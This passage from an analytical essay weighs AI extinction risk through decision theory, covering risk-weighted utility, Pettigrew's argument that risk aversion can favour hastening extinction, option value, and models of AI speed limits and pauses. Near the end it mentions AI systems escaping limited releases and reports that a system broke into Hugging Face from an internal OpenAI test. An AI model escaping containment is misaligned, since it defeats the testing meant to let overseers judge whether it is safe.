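Opponents also went to court, but Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that no lawsuit had got past questions of jurisdiction to a ruling on the danger. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but this does not confirm Mangano's figure, because the Earth would probably have survived even if the risk had been one in 1,000.

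Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid ordinary acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will end the world, but they answer that holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The reasoning matters most for people who consider extinction from AI almost impossible. Allowing for a small chance of error might raise a moderate estimate of 10% only to 10.001%, and it would lower an estimate as extreme as Yampolskiy's 99%.

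### Where the choice between B and C changes

Programme B averts 500,000 expected deaths. The number that programme C averts depends on the chance of extinction and on the share of that risk it removes. The two programmes are equally good when the chance of extinction is:

break-even probability = 500,000 ÷ (share of the risk that C removes × 8 billion)

If C removes one-hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability is 0.625%. At the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38%, C averts about 304,000 expected deaths, and B is better. At the tournament AI experts' median of 3%, C averts 2.4 million, nearly five times as many as B. Of the 2026 panel's rough figures, 0.5% favors B and 2.5% favors C. If the 2023 researchers' 5% is right, C is better as long as extinction accounts for more than an eighth of that figure.

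The answer depends just as much on how well programme C works.

| Share of the extinction risk that C removes | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.0625% |
| One-hundredth | 0.625% |
| One-thousandth | 6.25% |
| One ten-thousandth | 62.5% |

C is better than B at both of the tournament's medians if it removes a tenth of the risk, but worse at both if it removes a thousandth. An agency could therefore learn more by testing whether safety research works than by commissioning another survey.

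An agency that is unsure of the probability can use an average of the estimates, weighted by how much it trusts each one, because C's expected benefit rises in proportion to the risk. Suppose the agency has an argument that the risk is practically zero but would accept the experts' 3% if the argument were wrong. It should choose B only if it is more than 79% sure the argument is right. If it is 70% sure, the average risk is 0.9% and C is better.

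These calculations count only people now alive. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, every estimate of extinction in the table favours C.

### Policies that do not depend on the estimate

Some measures are worthwhile even if AI never causes extinction. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives estimates by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. The estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

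A reduction from 1.5% to 0.4% would avert 1,100 expected deaths a year, worth $11 billion at $10 million per life. The measures would be justified if they cost less than that, whatever the chance of extinction. These forecasts also rely on judgement, but the danger is more similar to past events, and researchers can test the abilities that raise it.

On Bostrom's assumptions, delaying AI by a year would benefit people now alive only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. The superforecasters estimate the risk at 0.38%, so even eliminating it would not justify the delay. If the risk is 3%, as the experts estimate, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of it.

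Large budgets for safety research fall between these cases. Growiec and Prettner find them justified under a wide range of assumptions, even when the probability of extinction is low, but in Jones's model the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1%. A government can fund inexpensive research without settling this dispute, but it needs at least a rough estimate of the probability to justify spending several per cent of national income.

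### Evidence that would narrow the range

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find near-term events that would change their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Forecasters can say in advance how each answer would affect their views, which makes it harder for them to explain away bad predictions later.

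A few such answers may not resolve much of the disagreement. In a follow-up to the tournament, 22 people with opposing views discussed the risk at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of the most informative near-term questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Hickman notes that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in how the two groups saw the world.

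The speed of AI progress should be more informative. The 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and by 2030 everyone will know which scenario was closer. Tests of specific abilities can give answers sooner. The median respondent in the biology study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, existing models already matched the team.

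Smaller accidents could also show which theories are right. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of rare disasters correctly predicts how often milder ones happen. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Investigators could study how each event began, whether people noticed in time and what stopped it from spreading. That would provide data on several of the steps that lead to extinction, but not on whether anyone would survive the last step.

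Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is unclear which precautions forecasters assume. A forecaster might give a low estimate because they think AI is safe, or because they expect governments to act in time. Researchers could distinguish these reasons by asking for the chance of extinction with and without a particular measure, as the biology study did for epidemics.

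## Three kinds of risk aversion and where each one points

Risk-averse people who accept the same probability of extinction can still disagree about what caution requires, and so about which programmes to fund. Some want to guard against the worst possible outcome. Others object to spending money on a programme that will almost certainly change nothing, and still others distrust any programme whose odds nobody can establish.

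Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) models these three kinds of risk aversion separately. They differ from θ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A person can have any of them while counting every life saved equally.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known theory of aversion to bad outcomes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak explains that it adds to expected utility a measure of how much a person cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak offers the theory as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose.

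For an option with two possible outcomes, the calculation starts from the worse one and adds part of the improvement:

value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r converts a probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance into a weight of 25%. A coin toss for 100 units of utility or nothing is then worth 25 instead of 50.

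In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, yet choosing the first seems reasonable. A flattening utility curve can't explain that choice, because the hundredth new species pleases Sheila as much as the first.

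With r(p) = p², programme A scores 29,250, which is the amount by which it reduces the risk-weighted loss. Without it, there is a 10% chance of avoiding the 100,000 deaths, which gets a weight of 1%, so the loss is 99,000. With it, the chance is 55% and the weight 30.25%, so the loss is 69,750. The table values each programme alone, as if the other two dangers did not exist.

| Programme | Expected deaths averted | Risk-weighted score | Score ÷ expected deaths averted |
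|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,000 | 29,250 | 0.65 |
| B | 500,000 | 955,000 | 1.91 |
| C | 800,000 | about 1.58 million | 1.98 |

Putting all three dangers into one calculation changes each score by about 3% at most, provided the dangers are independent.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare catastrophe. A 1% chance of extinction leaves a 99% chance of escape, and 99% squared is about 98%, so extinction gets a weight of almost 2%. In the same way, B's disaster, at 5%, gets a weight of almost 10%. Because B and C gain by nearly the same proportion, the chance of extinction at which C overtakes B barely moves, from 0.625% to 0.60%. A loses ground because its harm is so likely that avoiding it is the lucky outcome, and this weighting discounts lucky outcomes.

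Aversion to bad outcomes moves money from common harms to rare disasters, but it doesn't single out extinction, because the weight on an outcome depends on its probability and rank, not on how terrible it is. Bottomley and Williamson's *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) criticises both Buchak's theory and expected utility for not allowing attitudes to risk to depend on the stakes. Someone who wants more caution about eight billion deaths than about 50 million, beyond what the difference in numbers justifies, needs another rule or a reason to think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

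### Wanting to make a difference

A funder with difference-making risk aversion looks at what the programme itself achieves, so the worst outcomes are that the money changes nothing or does harm. Duffy and a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, adapted Buchak's formula to this attitude by applying the weights to the change a programme causes rather than to the state of the world.

The same squared weighting now reverses the order of the three programmes. A has a 45% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths. Squaring 45% gives a weight of 20.25%, so A scores 20,250. B has a 1% chance of preventing 50 million deaths and scores 5,000. C has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing eight billion deaths, which squares to one in 100 million, so it scores 80.

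Milder aversion can favour B. If the weight is p raised to some power, C ranks first for powers below about 1.1, B from there to about 1.63, and A above that. Rethink Priorities describes the strength of people's aversion by the chance of success they would need to gamble on saving 1,000 people rather than save ten for certain. Someone who maximises expected value needs a chance above 1%. Someone who needs at least 3% would not fund any of the existential risk projects that Duffy modelled. A 3% threshold corresponds to a power of about 1.3, at which B ranks first in the example here. Squaring p is much more cautious and corresponds to a 10% threshold.

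These scores depend on what counts as making a difference. They give C credit only if it prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened, but a funder might count lowering the risk as a difference in itself. If the agency knew that C would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would be certain of making that difference, and its aversion would give it no reason to mark C down. In practice, nobody knows how large the cut would be, or whether there would be one.

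### Distrusting unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin with an unknown bias, even if they have no idea which way the bias runs. Maximin and maxmin expected utility are extreme ways of acting on uncertainty about probabilities, since they rank options only by their worst case. Duffy's less extreme method averages many estimates of a project's effect, with extra weight on the worst ones.

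Ambiguity aversion can favour C or count against it, depending on what is unknown. Uncertainty about the size of the danger can favour C, because the worse estimates are the ones in which extinction is likely, but uncertainty about whether C would work counts against it. Suppose two estimates of C's effect are equally plausible. In the first, C cuts the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points and saves 2.4 million expected lives. In the second, C raises the chance by 0.01 points, perhaps by making developers overconfident, for an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The plain average is 800,000 lives saved. If the agency gives the worse estimate more than about 59% of the weight, C falls below B, and at 75% C's expected benefit is zero.

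A and B could also backfire, but officials can often see when a programme against a common harm is failing and stop it.

### How the ranking of causes changed

Duffy's report applied these attitudes to charities and to hypothetical projects for reducing existential risk. The projects were not specifically about AI. The "risky" ones had higher expected value than the "safer" ones but were more likely to achieve nothing or increase the danger. Duffy also varied how long a success would matter, using either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

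In the table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, a score of 4 at least 10,000, and so on. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | No risk aversion | Aversion to bad outcomes | Aversion to making no difference | Strong ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
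| Risky, long-lasting effect | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer, long-lasting effect | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter effect | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer, shorter effect | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With aversion to bad outcomes, the risky, long-lasting project stayed in first place. With aversion to making no difference, every existential risk project scored below zero. Strong ambiguity aversion ruled out the risky projects and left the safer long-lasting one in first place. With milder ambiguity aversion, the risky long-lasting project still scored 3.

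Difference-making aversion doesn't always favour present harms either. Duffy included a campaign for road safety laws in developing countries, with about a 24% chance of success. Its expected value was about the same as that of malaria nets, but low to moderate aversion to having no effect cut its relative value by at least half. Lobbying for a law against biased algorithms would lose value for the same reason.

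Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses, and the results apply only to small amounts of spending at one time. The negative scores also depend heavily on the chance that a project backfires. The table is better evidence that the attitudes conflict than it is for any particular project's score.

### Whether risk-weighting is rational

Many decision theorists reject Buchak's theory because it breaks the independence axiom, under which a part that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The usual test is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) gives a version in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the gamble chosen.

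| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People tend to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. On tickets 90 to 100, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. On every other ticket, the two gambles in each pair pay the same as each other. So no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes expected utility agree with both preferences.

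Squared weighting favors gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, gamble 1 is worth 1 and gamble 2 about 0.99, while gamble 3 is worth about 0.012 and gamble 4 is worth 0.02. Buchak considers such preferences reasonable and concludes that the axiom is too strict.

Defenders of the axiom reply that breaking it leads to bad choices when a decision comes in stages, as in the money pump. *Risk*, a chapter from a decision theory course, calls this kind of argument influential, and Briggs pressed a version of it against Buchak. Suppose someone who uses squared weighting is about to choose between gambles 1 and 2. A friend offers to tell them first whether the ticket is above 89, and to pay them a small bonus for listening. If they learn that it is, they will prefer gamble 2, which then offers a ten-in-eleven chance of $5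 million, to a certain $1 million. They foresee this, and because they now prefer gamble 1, they refuse both the information and the bonus. Taking the bonus and then choosing gamble 1 would have left them better off whatever the ticket.

Buchak answers that this depends on how people plan. A "resolute" chooser makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, so they take the bonus and keep gamble 1. A "sophisticated" chooser treats their later self almost as another person, whose decisions they can predict but not control. For them, the bonus with gamble 1 was never available, so they did not turn it down. Only a naive chooser, who ignores what they will prefer later, picks something worse than an available alternative, and Buchak agrees that this is irrational.

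Both answers have drawbacks for a public agency. A resolute agency would have to keep to its plan even after new evidence made another plan look better. A sophisticated one might refuse a free study of AI risk. Buchak also concedes that her theory makes it harder to simplify decisions by valuing their parts separately.

Pettigrew defended expected utility theory against Buchak in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), arguing that it could accommodate the same preferences as her theory. Buchak replied that his method combines how much people value outcomes and how they feel about risk into a single number with no clear meaning. Pettigrew has since used Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism.

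### When survival is the gamble

In the calculations for programmes A, B and C, extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew adds a worse one, a long future in which nearly everyone suffers, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Survival then becomes a gamble between a very good future and a very bad one, and extinction is the safe option.

Suppose a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 30% chance of a bad one, worth −1, while extinction counts as 0. The expected value of survival is +0.4. Squared weighting reduces the good future's weight from 70% to 49%, so survival's value becomes −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, just below extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) use these numbers in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew. If the chance of a good future were above about 71%, survival would rank above extinction.

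This example compares certain survival with certain extinction, and smaller changes in the chance of extinction can have the opposite effect. If there is a 10% chance of extinction and the remaining probability is split 70 to 30 as before, the value falls to −0.07. Adding extinction as a middle outcome lowers the weight of the good future from 0.49 to 0.40, but lowers the weight of the bad future only from 0.51 to 0.47. With these numbers, someone who ranked certain extinction above certain survival would still have a reason to fund programme C, which slightly lowers a small risk of extinction.

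Pettigrew's own model does favour small increases in the risk of extinction. It assigns a probability of 1% to extinction within a century, one in 100,000 to a billion years of great happiness, and one in ten million to a billion years of misery. Almost all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth very little by comparison. Expected value favours survival because great happiness is a hundred times as likely as misery.

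Raising probabilities to the power 1.5, which is milder than squaring, cuts the weight of the happy future to about one in 32 million and raises that of the miserable one to about one in 6.7 million, so the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one. A donor slightly more risk-averse than this should prefer a charity that makes a painless extinction a little more likely over one that makes it less likely.

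The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. At a power of 1.5, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. At a power of 1.6, even an eightfold increase does not reverse it. The one-in-ten-million chance of misery is also an assumption, and no evidence establishes the figure.

Pettigrew does not advise anyone to act on this. He accepts the longtermists' view of what makes a future valuable and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that something in the longtermists' ethics is wrong, but Pettigrew writes "I confess, I don't know" about the overall lesson. The result still challenges longtermists, who ask people to follow calculations with tiny probabilities and vast values against their intuitions. If a modest change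 in attitude to risk reverses the result, longtermists have to defend their own attitude to risk as well as their numbers.

Buchak draws a different conclusion from her theory. According to an earlier version of Pettigrew's paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), she argued in a 2019 lecture that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people now alive, and that their health should come before improving the chances of a wonderful far future.

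### Whose attitude to risk counts

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight climbers roped together. The leader must decide whether to go on without consulting the others. Five of the eight would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit, and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is indifferent to risk might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

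Buchak's principle is stricter. When choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown, she would use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She suggests that the limit of reasonableness is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Squared weighting gives the worse half three times as much weight as the better half.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except when acting as their legal proxy or elected representative. They also think many people want the leader to turn back for a simpler reason, that going on would expose the others to serious harm without their consent. The same idea would explain why it seems acceptable for a doctor to perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. They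 do not claim that there is a duty to avoid imposing such risks, only that such a duty would explain these intuitions more naturally than Pettigrew's principle does. If they are right, a private foundation could ignore other people's attitudes to risk, but an elected government might not be able to, because it falls under the exception for elected representatives.

Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not fit Pettigrew's calculation. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences in the ticket puzzle. The first policy gives Afryea gamble 1 and Beom-seok gamble 4, and the second gives them gambles 2 and 3. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same amounts, though possibly to different people. Anyone who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the policies, however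 risk-averse they are.

Mogensen argues that respecting these two people requires at least choosing the policy they both prefer. That means looking at each person's prospects separately, whereas Pettigrew applies an average attitude to risk to everyone's total welfare. Pettigrew has replied that morality already settles what is valuable, so only the choice of an attitude to risk needs to be justified to the people affected. Mogensen answers that a duty to justify even that choice must come from something other than producing good outcomes. If so, the extended argument might persuade people who reject the longtermists' ethics, but it was meant to challenge people who accept them.

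### People who may never exist

Large decisions about AI would affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are ever born. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difficulty this creates with a prospective parent. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the attitude of the child it produces, because the first child's risk aversion favours having waited and the second child's love of risk favours having taken the gamble.

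The parent could judge each option by the attitude to risk the child would have if raised that way. But that can favour raising a child in a slightly worse place merely because children there learn to like risk, which also seems absurd.

Mogensen finds a more basic problem. To work out what a gamble is worth to Afryea, we need to know how well off she would be in every outcome. If she never exists in some of them, she has no level of welfare there, not even zero. The gamble's value to her is then undefined, and so is any total that includes it. We can leave out everyone who might not exist, but then the calculation takes almost no account of the far future.

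These objections weaken the claim that everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future people, but not the narrower argument, because a donor who is personally risk-averse doesn't need to consider anyone else's attitude to risk.

### Improving the future instead

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reply that, if the danger is a miserable future, a risk-averse donor can try to make misery less likely without making extinction more likely. In the example with a 70% chance of a good future, moving ten percentage points from the bad future to extinction raises the value from −0.02 to +0.13. Moving them to the good future instead raises it to +0.28. For any given cut in the chance of misery, moving that probability to the good future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

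Preventing terrible futures while humanity survives may be harder than preventing them through extinction, since threats such as totalitarianism could return many times over a long future. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Few people would volunteer, and violent attempts could leave survivors in a world with more suffering and less cooperation. Trying to end humanity might therefore make the terrible futures it was meant to prevent more likely.

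Pettigrew tested what happens if the money also improves the future. With squared weighting, the pro-extinction charity still ranks higher even when the odds of a happy future over a miserable one rise eighteenfold. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, a small improvement is enough to reverse the ranking. But the test applies the same improvement to both charities, so it doesn't compare hastening extinction with spending all the money on a better future.

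For AI, that alternative would include work to stop a government or company from using advanced systems to establish a permanent dictatorship. A donor who fears misery more than extinction could fund that work before programme C, but a donor with the same attitude to risk who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction would not have that reason to do so.

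## What irreversibility adds to the case for waiting

Even someone with no aversion to risk can have a reason to delay a decision they could not reverse. They may know more later, and that knowledge is useful only if they can still act on it. Because extinction would end every later choice, this could be a strong reason to slow AI down, depending on what people would learn during the delay and what they would lose by waiting.

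### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to build on natural areas that can never be restored. If the owners expect to learn how much such an area is worth, they should be slower to build than average costs and benefits suggest. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

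Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 10% chance that it also causes a permanent loss of 150. Deploying now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average. Waiting one period gives up the first 10, but if the developer learns in that time whether the system is safe, they will deploy it only if it is. There is a 90% chance that it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

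Now suppose the developer could stop the harm after the first period, but would lose 15 and the second period's benefit by doing so. Deploying now brings 10 for certain, a 90% chance of another 10, and a 10% chance of losing 15, for an expected total of 17.5. Waiting is still worth 9, so the developer should deploy now and stop any harm later.

If the loss is permanent but the developer learns nothing by waiting, they face the same 10% chance one period later, with only one period of benefit left. Deploying then would be worth −5, so they would never deploy, and waiting is worth zero.

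| Can the developer stop the harm? | Does waiting reveal the truth? | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 5 | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 17.5 | 9 |
| No | No | 5 | 0 |

Waiting is better only in the first row, where the harm is permanent and the developer learns something before risking it. Even then, tests during the wait would have to catch a dangerous system at least 71% of the time.

The probability and the size of the loss still matter. If the chance of the permanent loss were 1% instead of 10%, deploying now would be worth 18.5 and waiting would be worth 9.9, even with perfect learning. The two options are equally good when the chance is about 7%, or about 0.07% if the loss is 15,000 instead of 150.

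### Which AI harms are permanent

Every death is irreversible, but not every deadly risk is a reason to wait. If a chatbot contributes to a user's death, the developer can still change or withdraw the product before it harms anyone else. A regulator who looks only at totals might therefore let people use the product and learn from what happens, since the policy can be reversed later. The knowledge gained from the first victims' deaths would help only other people, and option value does not account for that unfairness.

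With open-weight models, the irreversible step is publishing the files, which comes before any harm occurs. A developer could instead first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the files later. Waiting keeps the choice open and gives up fairly little, because customers can use the model in the meantime. Waiting is less useful if a competitor is about to publish a similar model anyway, or if the model is too weak to do much damage.

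Entrenched power is partly irreversible. Dictatorships have fallen, though one that used AI for surveillance and policing might be much harder to remove. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each decade would last about a thousand years on average. Such a regime would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived under it, but unlike extinction, it would leave people who might eventually recover.

Extinction leaves nobody alive, but in the option-value calculation it differs from other harms mostly in degree, because the permanent loss is much larger. Valuing extinction at Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives already includes everything that survivors could have gone on to do, so adding a penalty for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. Option value gives a reason to learn before acting, rather than a further penalty.

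Extinction does differ in kind in one respect, because nobody would survive to learn from it. People have to learn about it beforehand, from theory, tests and smaller accidents, and some of those tests might be dangerous.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use similar reasoning to ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if the disaster comes, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. A planner acting for society should let a sector switch when:

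extra output now > chance that disaster strikes now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if the sector is stuck

If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. If some sectors cannot switch back, adoption should be gradual. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the planner can let riskier sectors adopt the technology over time. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, and the caution comes entirely from the chance that a sector will be unable to switch back.

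The numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's updating rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

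If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because the damage grows with its capabilities. Faster progress also makes output in the distant future more important, so a short early delay sacrifices relatively little output. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, adoption should be faster when progress is faster.

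Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes, for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation but less plausible for loss of control, because nobody can watch how a system behaves before anyone has built it.

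### Learning by use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators discover a harm only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, so half adoption gives a 50% chance of discovery and full adoption makes it certain.

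The table shows how much of the technology society should adopt in the first period under his model, if the harm is five times as large as the benefit and both periods count equally.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning possible | Learning by use, adoption reversible | Learning by use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
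| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 22%, using the technology produces a small expected loss. A regulator who can reverse the decision should still allow full adoption for one period, because what the regulator learns is worth that loss. If adoption is permanent, a partial trial is best. At 15%, the technology is worth adopting even without learning, but permanence is a reason to adopt it only partly.

Gans also considers learning about a technology in a laboratory, without adopting it. Laboratory learning gives no reason to change the pace of adoption if adoption is reversible, but if it is irreversible, an optimist should slow down and wait for the results, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. So the two papers differ mainly on how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

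Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the damage in his model shrinks in proportion to adoption. The risk of extinction might not shrink in this way. Suppose, in the earlier example, that we learn nothing by waiting, but a trial at one-tenth of full scale reveals whether the system is dangerous. If the trial also risks only one-tenth of the permanent loss, it is worth 8.6, nearly as much as finding out without any loss. If a dangerous system would cause the full loss of 150 even in a small trial, the trial is worth −4.9, so never deploying is better.

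A faulty tutoring program in a few schools is close to the first case. An AI system that could escape from a limited release is closer to the second. Useful knowledge about extinction risk therefore has to come mainly from contained tests. These tests are not perfectly safe either, since the system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from an internal OpenAI test.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

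*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal something about the dangers. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to go ahead than society would be, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

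The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology. It then forbids the company to exceed that level in each period, but lets it do as it likes below the cap. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company that is keener on the technology than society is may still go slowly to keep its options open in case of bad news, and society benefits from that restraint too.

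Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit guarantees society an expected result at least as good as the regulator could achieve by direct control, whatever the company knows. No other policy guarantees more. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. A fixed pause does not adapt in this way, and a government might come under pressure to end it early or keep it too long.

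The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the regulator's information. A regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and a company that makes the same mistake will develop all the way to the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them. The model also assumes that the company is never more cautious than society, which seems likely for firms in a race.

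They judge that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. But hindsight is a weak test of a decision to wait. In the worked example, waiting is the better choice even though it proves unnecessary nine times out of ten.

### What a pause has to produce

Waiting can also give people time to reduce a danger, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's result still holds if it does. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) calculates how long that might take. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The danger comes partly from running the current AI and partly from training a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both.

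Gan's scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in virtually all mental tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 75% figure is an assumption and is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers.

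A regulator wants to promise that the danger will never exceed about 5% a month and that no stage of progress will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline matters because a rival could overtake a laboratory that waited longer. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from just running the final model would be 57 times the limit, so the laboratory has to halve it almost six times. Even with all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay.

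That leaves some room, but no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan describes one plan that works if it is at least 69% as productive. The laboratory does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original path of development. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only a quarter of the share of computing it would have taken before, and the rest can go to more safety research. At the 69% level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

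Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the world spends longer with each dangerous AI system. One rule in the model holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power. When safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

In that case, a 12-month pause at the very start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would resume with more computing power and spend less time at the later, more dangerous stages. Gan assumes that rushing through those stages adds no danger of its own, which critics of pauses would dispute.

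The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting to pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Pausing too early is therefore only slightly worse than pausing at the best time. Pausing very late can increase the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge.

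### What a pause can lose for good

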